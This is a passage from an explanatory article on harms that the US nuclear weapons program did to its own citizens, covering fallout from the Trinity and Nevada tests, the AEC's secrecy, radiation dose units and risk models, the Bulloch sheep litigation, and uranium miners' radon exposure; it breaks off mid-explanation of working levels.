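# Harms to Their Own Citizens by States That Won Strategic Technology Races

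## The nuclear arms race and how radiation harm is measured

In a strategic technology race, states compete to get a technology first because they expect the loser to be at the winner's mercy. The race to build nuclear weapons is the classic case. The United States got the atomic bomb first and came out of the Cold War ahead of its rival, but many of the people its weapons program injured were Americans: families downwind of the test sites, uranium miners, workers in the weapons plants, soldiers, and patients on whom doctors experimented. The Soviet Union, Britain and France harmed their own people in the same way. Interest in this history has grown lately because governments and companies now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a race too.

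### The race

The American project began out of fear of a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler pressed the British and American governments to build a bomb first. Washington launched the Manhattan Project, the army's secret bomb program, in 1942. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, which took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. The work continued, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) quotes the project's director, General Leslie Groves, describing a wider aim than beating Germany, which was "to keep as much knowledge as possible from all other nations".

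The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Proposals for international control had failed. After the Soviet test, according to Shapin, officials in Washington valued secrecy as a way of staying ahead. The United States set off its first hydrogen bomb, which fuses light nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones, in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. The largest of these weapons had thousands of times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2022) reports that the two countries carried out 176 tests in 1961 and 1962 alone, with a combined force of 264 megatons (264 million tons of TNT). In 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop testing everywhere except underground. France kept testing in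 the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Whether the United States won the nuclear arms race depends on how winning is defined. It built both atomic and hydrogen bombs first, and it outlasted the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991, though historians still disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the collapse. But the purpose of being first was to gain decisive power over the loser, and the United States had that power for at most four years. Soviet engineers caught up and then set off much bigger explosions. Von Hippel puts Soviet tests from 1958 to 1962 at 236 megatons, compared with 77 for the United States, Britain and France combined. Before long each side could destroy the other, regardless of which had built the weapons first. Germany, the original opponent in the race, turned out never to have come close to building a bomb.

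### One agency for bombs and for safety

In January 1947 the program passed from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran it until 1975. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb, and let it build bombs if the President consented at least once a year. The act also told the commission to protect health, but left it discretion through phrases such as "as the Commission may determine". The AEC wrote the safety rules for its contractors, and its own employees inspected the work.

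Some details of the law show that its drafters paid more attention to military needs and production than to health and safety. It gave the armed services a liaison committee that could take complaints about the commission as far as the President, but created no equivalent for public health. It required four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application, and none for safety. Its licensing system for uranium applied only once the ore had left the ground, which mattered a good deal to miners because it left their work uncovered.

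The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a medical division within the year. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, described this history in its final report of October 1995. According to ACHRE's *The Atomic Energy Commission and Postwar Biomedical Radiation Research*, a panel of outside doctors advised the AEC in June 1947 that its "absolute monopoly" of new tools and knowledge brought duties, including to anyone who might suffer from "its negligence or ignorance". That monopoly was also the best argument for making the AEC responsible for both production and safety, because in 1947 hardly anyone outside it knew enough to regulate it. But this meant that the people who could slow down a plant or cancel a test for safety reasons also had to keep up the supply of bombs. The arrangement later extended to nuclear power. The historian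 J. Samuel Walker (1997) notes that until 1975 the AEC also had the main responsibility for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear energy.

The AEC did all this in secret. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Earlier secrecy rules had covered particular documents, but this one covered a whole subject, so a new fact about it was "born secret", in a later phrase that Shapin quotes. Disclosure with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. The fear behind the law was reasonable enough, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had passed bomb designs to Moscow. AEC policy, set out in the agency's paper *Control of Information*, also required that non-critical information reach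 the public. But the AEC decided what was critical, and the definition of restricted data was so broad that it could include a fallout reading or a record of what a plant had released.

ACHRE found that in 1947, advisers to the Veterans Administration recommended a "publicized" program to promote radioisotopes in medical research and a "confidential" one to deal with possible claims from veterans harmed by radiation.

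When the AEC was five years old, *Time* reported that the public could not see any definite figures about its performance, and called this secrecy "absolutely necessary". A congressional committee was supposed to watch the agency from the inside. The committee's chairman had been the law partner of the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, and critics complained that now nobody was watching anybody. Dean himself told the magazine that the big problem was that "the public is not in it".

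### Curies, rads, rems and sieverts

A curie is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays per second. Engineers report leaks and releases in curies, but the number of curies alone is not enough to determine how much harm a release did. The harm also depends on the substance, whether people breathed it in or swallowed it, and its half-life, the time it takes for half its atoms to decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, while carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years.

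The other three units describe what happens in the body. ACHRE's *How Do We Measure the Biological Effects of External Radiation?* gives the steps. A rad is an absorbed dose: 100 ergs of energy, a tiny amount, in each gram of tissue. "In each gram" is the part to remember, because 100 rad to the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, involves far less energy than 100 rad to the whole body. Some kinds of radiation also do more damage than others for the same energy. To allow for this, physicists multiply the rads by a quality factor, and the result is in rem:

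dose in rem = dose in rad × quality factor

The factor is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons. It is 20 for alpha particles, the heavy fragments that plutonium and radon gas's decay products emit, so one rad of alpha radiation in a miner's lung counts as 20 rem. The modern unit is the sievert (Sv), which equals 100 rem; a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. A final adjustment weights each organ's dose by the organ's sensitivity to radiation and adds the results to give an "effective dose" for the whole person.

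Americans receive about 3 mSv of radiation a year from natural sources, mostly radon, according to the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006). The usual legal limit for an American radiation worker is 50 mSv a year. A whole-body dose of several sieverts received at once can kill within weeks.

### The straight line and its critics

Large doses of radiation cause cancer. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki who received between about 100 and 4,000 mSv had more cancers than normal, and the excess of solid tumors rose roughly in a straight line with dose. Below 100 mSv, the excess is so small that it is hard to detect statistically. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model extends the line down to zero dose, so under this model halving the dose halves the risk, and every dose carries some risk.

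The case for drawing it that way is partly physical. A single track of radiation through a cell's nucleus can cause DNA damage that the cell repairs wrongly. A smaller dose means fewer tracks, but each is just as dangerous. There is also some direct evidence from low doses. The National Research Council cites a British survey that found 40 percent more cancer in children who had received only 10 to 20 mSv, most of them before birth.

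The main criticism is that the low end of the line is extrapolated. The American Nuclear Society, in *A better model?*, points out that the survivor data are not definitive for doses like those of routine work. The survivors also received their dose in an instant, whereas a plant worker receives it over years, which gives cells time to repair themselves. This complaint was fair for a long time, because until 2005 essentially no large study had directly shown a risk from drawn-out exposure (Beyea 2012). Some critics argue that doses below some threshold are safe, or even that small doses are beneficial. Others think that small doses do more harm than the line implies.

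The Council considered both camps and sided with neither. It found that the studies claiming a threshold either compared whole regions instead of individual people or picked out results that did not represent the research. It also acknowledged that the true risk could be two or three times higher or lower than its own estimate, and that the pooled studies of nuclear workers were consistent with anything from a reduced risk at low doses to double the accepted risk. UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, has reviewed the biology of low doses four times since 1994, most recently in 2021, and each time concluded that the biology supports LNT. Regulators also keep the model for the practical reason that no better one is ready. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave that reason in July 2026, Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, even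 as it proposed to drop the rule that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable".

The critics are right that nobody has measured the risk of a very small dose of radiation, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. An official deciding whether to expose people needs an estimate of it.

### A thousand cancers that nobody can find

Suppose that ten million people each receive 1 mSv, about a third of what nature gives an American in a year. The Council estimates that 0.1 Sv causes about one extra cancer per 100 people over their lifetimes, or 0.1 cancers per person per sievert. Then:

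10,000,000 people × 0.001 Sv × 0.1 = 1,000 extra cancers

The same ten million people will have about 4.2 million cancers from other causes, at a rate of about 42 in every 100 people. Chance alone makes a total of that size vary by about 1,560 in either direction (the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.42 × 0.58), so the extra thousand would be impossible to distinguish from chance variation even with a perfect count. A slight change in smoking habits could change the total by many times more than the radiation did. The chance that the radiation caused any one patient's cancer is roughly 1 in 4,200.

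If the same total dose went to only 100,000 people, at 0.1 Sv each, the expected number of extra cancers would again be 1,000, but the background would be 42,000 and the chance variation only about 160. A careful study with a well-matched comparison group could detect that increase. It still could not identify which patients had cancer because of the radiation, since each would have about a 1 in 43 chance of being one of them.

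UNSCEAR advises against the first of these calculations. World Nuclear News reported in *UN approves radiation advice* that the committee does not recommend multiplying doses at or below natural background by large populations to estimate numbers of victims. UNSCEAR's *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2016) also distinguishes attributing an observed illness to radiation from inferring a risk. The figure of a thousand is an inferred risk based on LNT. If there is a dose threshold for harm, the true figure could be zero.

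In 1958, while he was still designing hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov estimated how many people fallout from nuclear tests would harm. Radioactive carbon from a test spreads through the whole atmosphere and gives people tiny doses for thousands of years. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov put the toll of all fallout at about 10,000 victims per megaton, and at 500,000 for the tests up to then. Von Hippel redid the carbon calculation with modern figures for all 440 megatons that states exploded in the air, and got 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses, mostly still to come. He adds that statistics will never detect these illnesses. Nearly all of the dose is far below the range in which anyone has measured an effect, so such totals depend on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that harm is proportional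 to dose even at the lowest doses.

### Delay, discounting and proof

Radiation cancers also appear after a delay, which doctors call latency. Leukemia can follow within a few years of exposure, but most solid tumors take ten years or more, and some take several decades. An AEC commissioner's full term was five years, so someone who approved a test in 1953 could expect to leave office before the first solid tumors appeared. The agency was abolished before many of the later ones did.

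Because these harms are anonymous and delayed, it is easy to give them less weight in a decision than the people who suffer them would. A test produces a better bomb this year, while the harm is a fraction of a percent added to a cancer rate decades later, among people nobody can name. Sakharov was already answering the usual arguments for dismissing such harms. To those who said that cosmic rays deliver a bigger dose than the tests, he replied that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, and that this did not make war normal. To those who compared fallout with car accidents, he replied that a careless driver is legally responsible, whereas with fallout "the crime cannot be punished" because nobody can prove that radiation caused any particular death.

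An American plaintiff faced this problem as well as the rule that bars many suits against the government. Civil courts ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the illness. For all cancers combined, the added risk from radiation would have to match the existing risk of 42 in 100. If risk rises in proportion to dose, that takes about 4 Sv, which would kill many people if received all at once. A plaintiff with a rare cancer strongly linked to radiation has a better chance of winning, but must still show what the dose was ten or thirty years later, and often the only people who had measured it worked for the AEC or its contractors.

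## Fallout from the tests in New Mexico and Nevada

People in central New Mexico were the first Americans who could never have proved what fallout did to them. On July 16, 1945, the army exploded a plutonium bomb there in the Trinity test, in a desert basin called Jornada del Muerto. The planners had looked for flat ground, clear weather and few neighbors, but it rained that night and many people lived nearby. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Collateral damage* (2023), nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles, some of them only 12 miles away. Popular Science's *Survivors of America's first atomic bomb test want their place in history* quotes Tina Cordova, a campaigner for the people downwind, who found 40,000 residents of the four surrounding counties in census records.

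### Trinity's neighbors

Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, foresaw the danger. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2024), Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people out. When James Nolan, a laboratory doctor, brought General Groves a plan for monitoring and evacuation, Groves asked him whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the sensational newspaper chain.

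Groves partly relented. Monitors would follow the cloud by car, and a detachment of soldiers would wait with trucks, tents and two days' supplies for 450 people. But he refused to tell nearby residents anything beforehand. According to *The Trinity Test*, a history funded by the federal Centers for Disease Control, he feared that elaborate precautions would draw attention to the test and that the news might reach Japan. He also worried about lawsuits, and he thought the danger would be modest if the weather was right.

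The doctors had to decide how much radiation would justify evacuating people. Their meters read in roentgens, a unit for gamma rays in air, and one roentgen gives the body roughly one rad. Los Alamos normally limited its workers to 0.1 roentgen a day, or 1.4 over two weeks. Two days before the test, the doctors set the limit for people living nearby at 75 roentgens over two weeks, more than fifty times as much. They were concerned about radiation sickness and hardly considered cancers that might appear decades later.

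The cloud drifted northeast, and by 8:30 that morning monitors in a canyon about 20 miles away measured around 20 roentgens an hour, above the 15 that the doctors had set as the highest safe peak. Near the hamlet of Bingham, readings reached 6.5 roentgens an hour, and the chief monitor sent a courier to report that projected doses were at 90 percent of the limit. The readings then fell, and the soldiers went home at 1 p.m. without evacuating anyone.

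After the bomb went off, the air base announced that an ammunition magazine had blown up and that gas shells might make it "desirable for the Army to temporarily evacuate a few civilians". Secrecy explains why nobody warned the ranchers before the test, but afterward the army had trucks and a public excuse for moving them. This weakens the usual defense that secrecy made an evacuation impossible.

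The day after the test, two doctors went back to the canyon and found an adobe house that was missing from the army's map. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their grandson. Los Alamos later estimated the dose at the house at 47 roentgens in two weeks, about 33 times the limit for workers over that period. By the National Research Council's estimate, that dose would give people of average age an extra cancer risk of nearly five in 100. The 47 roentgens is the dose for someone outdoors the whole time, so it overstates the family's external exposure. But it leaves out whatever they breathed in or swallowed, and they drank rainwater that had washed over fallout.

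Medical staff and intelligence agents visited the ranch at least seven times over the next two years, giving false reasons for coming even after the bombing of Hiroshima had made the weapon public. Louis Hempelmann, who directed the laboratory's medical work, said four decades later that some people had probably received too much radiation but that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

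### Why Nevada

Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief doctor, told Groves within a week of Trinity that the dust had been "a very serious hazard" over a band 90 miles long. He said future tests needed a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The United States held its next tests on Pacific atolls.

In December 1950 President Truman approved a test site in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas, and the AEC exploded the first bomb there the following month. A later federal court ruling in *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982) sets out the government's reasons. The Soviet Union had the bomb, and the AEC wanted to develop hydrogen weapons quickly. Pacific tests required shipping people and equipment across an ocean, whereas Nevada was close to the laboratories, so designers could try ideas and get results sooner and for less money. The Korean War had also made the Pacific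 range look vulnerable. None of these reasons addressed Warren's point about population. The AEC held its largest tests in the Pacific, where the people of the Marshall Islands were exposed to the fallout, but by 1962 it had also exploded 100 devices in the air or near the ground in Nevada, some with soldiers on maneuvers nearby.

Minutes that became public in the late 1970s give some idea of how the AEC commissioners talked about complaints. On February 23, 1955, a few days into a new series, Thomas Murray told his colleagues, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests—nothing." Willard Libby, a chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people had to learn to live with the facts of life, including fallout. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, remarked that the tests were all right as long as you didn't live next door, and the general manager added, "or live under it". The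 AEC often held back a shot for days because of the wind, but the commissioners would not accept an objection that threatened the program as a whole.

### From the cloud to a child's thyroid

When a nuclear bomb splits uranium or plutonium atoms, a few percent of the splits produce iodine-131. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) puts the release at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ decays per second, or about 170,000 curies, for each kiloton of explosive power. A 32-kiloton bomb would release about 5.5 million curies. After eighty days, or ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the iodine-131 is left.

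The iodine starts out as hot vapor and sticks to dust as the fireball cools. Heavy dust falls within hours, while finer particles drift for days until they settle or a storm washes them out, sometimes a thousand miles from Nevada. Some of the iodine that lands on pasture clings to the grass. A cow grazes a large area every day, so she takes in iodine that was spread thinly over it, and some of that iodine passes into her milk. The concentration in the milk peaks a few days after the fallout lands.

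A child who drinks that milk sends a good share of the iodine to the thyroid, because the gland needs iodine to make its hormones and cannot tell the radioactive kind from the ordinary kind. A one-year-old's thyroid weighs about 2 grams and an adult's about 20, so the same amount of iodine in the gland gives the child ten times the dose:

dose to the child ÷ dose to the adult = 20 g ÷ 2 g = 10

Small children also tend to drink more milk than adults. Toddlers whose families kept a cow and drank its milk the same day received the highest doses. Canned and powdered milk lost most of its iodine-131 in storage, and cows fed stored hay took in very little. No one told the families that switching to either for a few weeks would prevent most of the dose at little cost.

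### Shot Harry

At dawn on May 19, 1953, the AEC fired a 32.4-kiloton device named Harry from a 300-foot tower. Tower shots produced a lot of fallout because the fireball vaporized the tower's steel and sucked up soil, forming heavy particles that carried the radioactive material. The wind blew the cloud east over St. George, Utah, a town of about 5,000 people more than 100 miles away.

Frank Butrico, a federal radiation monitor there, saw his readings climb and arranged for the radio to tell people to stay indoors, but the fallout had already started to arrive. Officials lifted the advice around noon. Crews at roadblocks washed down cars, but nobody told parents to throw away the milk. Staying indoors for a morning reduces the gamma dose from passing dust, but it does not protect people from milk produced that week by cows that eat contaminated feed.

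In those years the AEC judged the safety of a test mainly by gamma radiation from outside the body. A decade later Harold Knapp, an analyst on its staff, estimated that infants in St. George who drank fresh local milk after the Harry test had received 120 to 440 rad to the thyroid. Some of Knapp's superiors resisted publishing the work. The advice to the public had changed little between the test and Knapp's study. In a 1957 booklet, the AEC told people near the site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

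### The sheep

Sheep deaths were the clearest early sign of a problem. In the spring of 1953, 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site, under the fallout paths of Harry and an earlier shot, Nancy. That season 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died. The AEC investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation had played no part in the deaths. The ranchers sued, and the Bulloch family brought the lead case.

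At the trial in 1956, the judge, Sherman Christensen, found that the government had been negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. The case then depended on whether fallout had killed the sheep. The government's experts said that it could not have, and blamed drought, malnutrition and disease. The ranchers' lawyer alleged a cover-up. Christensen could not believe this, reasoning that men who knew fallout had killed animals would also know that people nearby were in danger, and he ruled against the ranchers.

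Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out documents that the ranchers had not seen, and the case returned to the same judge. In his 1982 opinion Christensen found that the government had deceived the court in several ways:

- Since 1949, AEC contractors at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, had fed radioactive iodine to sheep. Some of the lambs were stillborn, others came out at half the normal weight or were too weak to stand and nurse, and ewes had too little milk. A government veterinarian had described the Utah lambs in almost the same terms. The AEC's experts did not discuss the lamb results at trial, and gave the court a report saying that the Utah sheep showed no such damage.
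- Two veterinarians on the first investigation, Robert Veenstra and Robert Thompsett, had concluded that radiation contributed to the deaths. An army veterinarian working for the defense pressed both to reconsider. He sent Thompsett a "model letter" of retraction, which Thompsett signed with minor changes.
- The ranchers asked in writing whether anyone on the investigation had disagreed with its report. The government replied that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed.
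- Its witnesses testified that the herds could not have received more than 5 roentgens. Figures in an AEC staff paper, read in context, pointed to 30 to 100 or more.

Christensen saw no central conspiracy or personal gain in this. He wrote that the motive was to keep the courts from interfering with testing. He left the question of whether fallout had killed the sheep for a new trial. Knapp now testified that it clearly had, while two other scientists calculated much lower doses.

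The new trial never took place, because in 1985 the federal appeals court reversed the trial judge. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for five of the seven judges. In the majority's view, the ranchers had everything they needed in 1956, since the Hanford results were public by 1953, the government's report cited them, and the ranchers knew that the veterinarians had changed their minds. The majority also thought the experts had a good scientific reason for setting the lambs aside, since the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not. It held that fraud on the court means something like corrupting a judge, which is far worse than withholding evidence. Two judges dissented, arguing that an appeals court should not overrule the judge who had watched the witnesses at both trials, and that a party who hides a document in a footnote cannot blame the other side for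 missing it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The thyroid evidence weighs seriously against the ranchers, though the investigators examined only a few surviving animals because the carcasses were gone. The reversal is less convincing on the government's conduct. The majority observed that experts do change their minds, but it is unusual for them to do so in a letter drafted by the other side, as happened here.

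### Warnings for film makers

In the fall of 1945, some Kodak film came out spotted. J. H. Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the spots to cardboard packaging from an Indiana mill that used river water contaminated with fallout from the Trinity test. He kept the discovery secret until 1949. When the Nevada tests began in January 1951, radioactive snow fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its main plant. The company complained and raised the possibility of a lawsuit. The AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance about tests and where it expected the fallout to go, so that they could protect their materials. It made no such arrangement with dairies or parents. This difference in treatment caused an outcry in the Senate when it came to light in 1997.

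Secrecy explains better than ignorance why the AEC warned Kodak but not parents, since the Hanford experiments had already shown AEC scientists how radioactive iodine affects grazing animals and their young. The AEC could confide in a few executives without alarming the country, whereas a warning about milk would have reached millions of people and probably strengthened opposition to testing. Kodak could also back up its threat by proving its losses, because fogged film turned up within weeks and a physicist could identify the substance responsible. Parents could make no comparable threat, because a thyroid cancer might not turn up until the 1970s and nothing would connect it to milk.

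### Leukemia in Utah

In 1979 Joseph Lyon and colleagues published the first influential study of cancer downwind of the Nevada tests, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared leukemia deaths among Utah children who grew up during the years of heavy testing with deaths among those who grew up before or after. They made this comparison separately for southern counties, which had high fallout, and northern counties, which had less. In the south, leukemia mortality was 2.44 times as high among children who grew up during the testing years as among the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.18 to 5.03.

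The main weakness of the study by Lyon's team is its comparison group. Before and after the testing, southern Utah's leukemia rate was about half the national rate, for unknown reasons, and the rate among exposed children was only slightly above the national rate. Charles Land and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) argued in 1984 that this unusually low starting point had produced most of the apparent rise. Lyon's team also knew only which counties the children lived in, not their individual doses.

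In 1990, a Utah team led by Walter Stevens published a case-control study comparing 1,177 people who had died of leukemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. The team estimated each person's bone marrow dose from fallout based on where and when they had lived. Across all ages and types of leukemia, the link with dose was weak and not statistically significant. For acute leukemia among people who were under 20 when exposed and died before 1964, the risk in the highest dose group was about eight times that in the lowest, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 32.

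A result in one subgroup out of many deserves suspicion, but this one fits other evidence that leukemia appears early after exposure and that children are the most sensitive. So fallout probably killed some children in southern Utah. The number was small, and neither study gives a usefully narrow estimate of it.

### The national thyroid dose

In 1983 Congress ordered a study of iodine-131 from the Nevada tests, and the NCI published it in 1997. Its scientists started with sheets of sticky film that had caught falling dust at 40 to 95 stations around the country in the 1950s. They used rainfall records to estimate fallout in the counties between stations, then traced the iodine through pasture and milk to the people who drank it. They estimated an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad for the 160 million Americans alive at the time. Small children received perhaps three to seven times the average.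 Some of the highest county averages, up to 16 rad, were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the test site.

Land and colleagues used these doses to project 49,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a 95 percent range of 11,300 to 212,000. Nearly all would be in people who were under 20 during the tests. The range is wide because neither the doses nor the effect of iodine-131 on a child's thyroid is well known. Most thyroid cancers respond to treatment, so the number of deaths would be far smaller. The National Academies reviewed the work in 1999 and advised against screening everyone exposed, because screening would find too many harmless lumps. The National Cancer Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Fallout Exposure* (2024) instead offers a calculator that people can use to estimate their own thyroid dose and risk.

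Some direct evidence comes from a 1993 study by Richard Kerber and colleagues of 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Doctors had examined their thyroids in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. Those whose thyroids had received more than 40 rad from fallout had 3.4 times the risk of a thyroid tumor, benign or malignant. The estimate rests on only 19 tumors, and the trend for cancers alone was not statistically significant.

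### Counting Trinity

The 1997 study left out the Trinity test, which the NCI covered in a set of papers on New Mexico in 2020. *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2020) estimated doses to five organs from 63 radioactive substances, by county, age and ethnic group. *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico* (Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied standard risk figures to those doses for the state's 581,489 residents in 1945. It projected 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers by 2034, 210 to 460 other solid cancers and up to 10 leukemias, each a 90 percent range. JD Supra, a legal news site, added the low ends and the high ends to report a total of 290 to 1,000. That is a reasonable summary, but the total is not itself a 90 percent range.

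These residents could expect about 183,000 solid cancers even without the fallout. Chance alone would shift that number by about 350, so a few hundred extra cases would be undetectable. An excess of thyroid cancer would be easier to detect. The study implies only two or three thousand cases over the whole period, which chance would shift by about 50, and fallout may account for 17 to 58 percent of the thyroid cancers in the five worst-hit counties. Someone counting carefully from the start might well have noticed the excess, but New Mexico had no statewide cancer registry until the 1960s.

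Local campaigners rejected the study. In *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government's False Narrative about Trinity Test*, Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety objects that the institute interviewed just 210 New Mexicans over 70 about how people ate and lived in the 1940s. A sample of 210 can be enough to estimate an average diet. A bigger problem is that they were recalling childhood meals from more than seventy years earlier, and nobody had checked food or people's bodies for contamination in 1945. The campaigners also point to infant deaths, which fell steadily in the area from 1940 to 1960 except in 1945, when they rose sharply in the three months after the test. The timing suggests a link, but it is hard to establish one without knowing the doses the babies or their mothers received.

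### Maps of the whole country

Philippe and colleagues mapped the fallout using reconstructed weather instead of data from old monitoring stations. They released their first maps in July 2023 and published a revised version in August 2026. For each of 94 tests, they divided a cloud of known height into nine million simulated particles and modeled how wind and rain would move them over ten days. They found that fallout from Trinity alone reached 46 states. When they repeated the Trinity simulation with ten slightly different versions of the July 1945 weather, the fallout reached 45 or 46 states every time.

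For tower shots, 97 percent of the team's county figures for iodine-131 fell within a factor of ten of the NCI's, and 59 percent fell within a factor of two. That is decent agreement between two separate methods, but not good enough to rely on for a single county. For bombs that exploded higher up, the standard assumption about particle size gave results that were on average more than ten times too low. The team then chose a wider spread of sizes because it matched the NCI figures, so the close match afterwards is not independent support. The maps also show radioactivity on the ground, from substances that last anywhere from seconds to decades, and the team did not convert it into doses or illnesses. "Reached 46 states" therefore describes only where the dust went, and most of those states received very little.

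The largest estimate of deaths comes from the economist Keith Meyers, who in 2017 compared annual death rates in American counties with the iodine-131 in their soil and milk. He concluded that the Nevada tests had contributed to between 340,000 and 690,000 deaths from 1951 to 1973. Estimates based on radiation dose are much lower. In 2006, Simon, Bouville and Land estimated that external radiation from Nevada and worldwide fallout combined would eventually cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal, plus some 1,800 deaths from leukemia.

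The advantage of Meyers's method is that it would pick up harms missing from the standard risk models. But even its low figure is more than 25 times the dose-based one, far beyond the factor of two or three that the National Research Council allowed for, and it covers only the years to 1973, before most of the solid tumors would have appeared. It is more likely that something else was changing in the same counties. Outside the Southwest, fallout came down with rain, often on farming country. Young people were leaving the farms in those decades, which raised county death rates by leaving an older population behind. Until someone rules out such explanations, the dose-based figures, with their wide ranges, are the better guide.

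### Baby teeth and the end of open-air testing

Some of the pressure to stop testing came from people who measured fallout themselves. In December 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, among them the physician Louise Reiss and the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking families to send in children's baby teeth to be tested for strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. The body treats strontium-90 like calcium, so it passes through milk into growing bones and teeth and stays there. Children got a button for each tooth, and by 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

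Louise Reiss published early results in *Science* in 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born as testing grew. The survey measured exposure and could not show that any child had become ill. It had a political effect because anyone could understand evidence from baby teeth and because the figures did not come from the AEC. Her husband, Eric Reiss, also a doctor, presented the findings to the Senate in August 1963 as it considered the treaty against open-air tests. It would be too much to credit the survey with the treaty, since other factors also mattered, above all the Cuban missile crisis of the previous year.

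Testing moved underground, which usually kept most of the fallout in. In December 1970, however, a shot called Baneberry cracked the desert floor and released several million curies of radioactive material. The last American nuclear test was in September 1992. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down three years later.

In the fall of 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy does the testing, that it constantly tests weapons in ways short of a nuclear explosion, and that later statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not clarify the order. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the Energy Department agency that looks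 after the weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts (NNSA 2026). The experiment imitated a way of muffling a nuclear test that China has allegedly been using in secret, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

The argument for a full American test is again that a rival may be getting ahead. The experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) thought a test would instead lead other countries to test as well, giving them a chance to catch up.

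## Uranium miners and the Navajo Nation

Much of the uranium for the bombs that spread fallout over Utah came from the same part of the country. In 1948 the AEC promised to buy all the ore anyone could dig, at a guaranteed price, because it wanted a domestic supply to replace ore from the Belgian Congo. Prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines in the region where Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado meet, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in them. Researchers studying fallout had to look for small increases in common cancers, but the increase among the miners was so large that a simple count of deaths revealed it. Officials knew of the danger and the remedy before most of these men went underground.

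### How radon reaches the lung

Uranium in rock slowly decays into radium, and radium decays into radon, a gas that seeps through the rock into the tunnels. Radon has a half-life of about four days, so miners exhale most of it before it decays. But radon that decays in the mine air becomes polonium, a solid, and then lead, bismuth and a second form of polonium. These "radon daughters" attach to dust or moisture within a minute. Miners' airways retain many of the daughters inhaled on dust and nearly all of those inhaled as single atoms.

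The polonium emits alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimeter in tissue. The skin's outer layer of dead cells would stop them, but the airway lining is thin enough in places for them to reach the living cells where lung cancers begin.

Ventilation works because radon's daughters need time to form. In still air they take about three hours to build up fully. A fan that replaces the air faster than that leaves the miner breathing mostly fresh radon, which does much less harm.

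### Working levels

Engineers measure the daughters in working levels (WL). The Federal Radiation Council's *Guidance for the Control of Radiation Hazards in Uranium Mining* (1967) defines one WL as any mixture of radon daughters in a liter of air that will release 130,000 million electron volts of alpha energy as it decays. That is roughly what 100 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) of radon produce when their daughters have built up fully. A working level month (WLM) is the exposure from breathing air at 1 WL for 170 hours:

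exposure in WLM = WL × hours ÷ 170

A man who spent a working year of 2,000 hours in air at 10 WL received:

10 × 2,000 ÷ 170 = about 118 WLM

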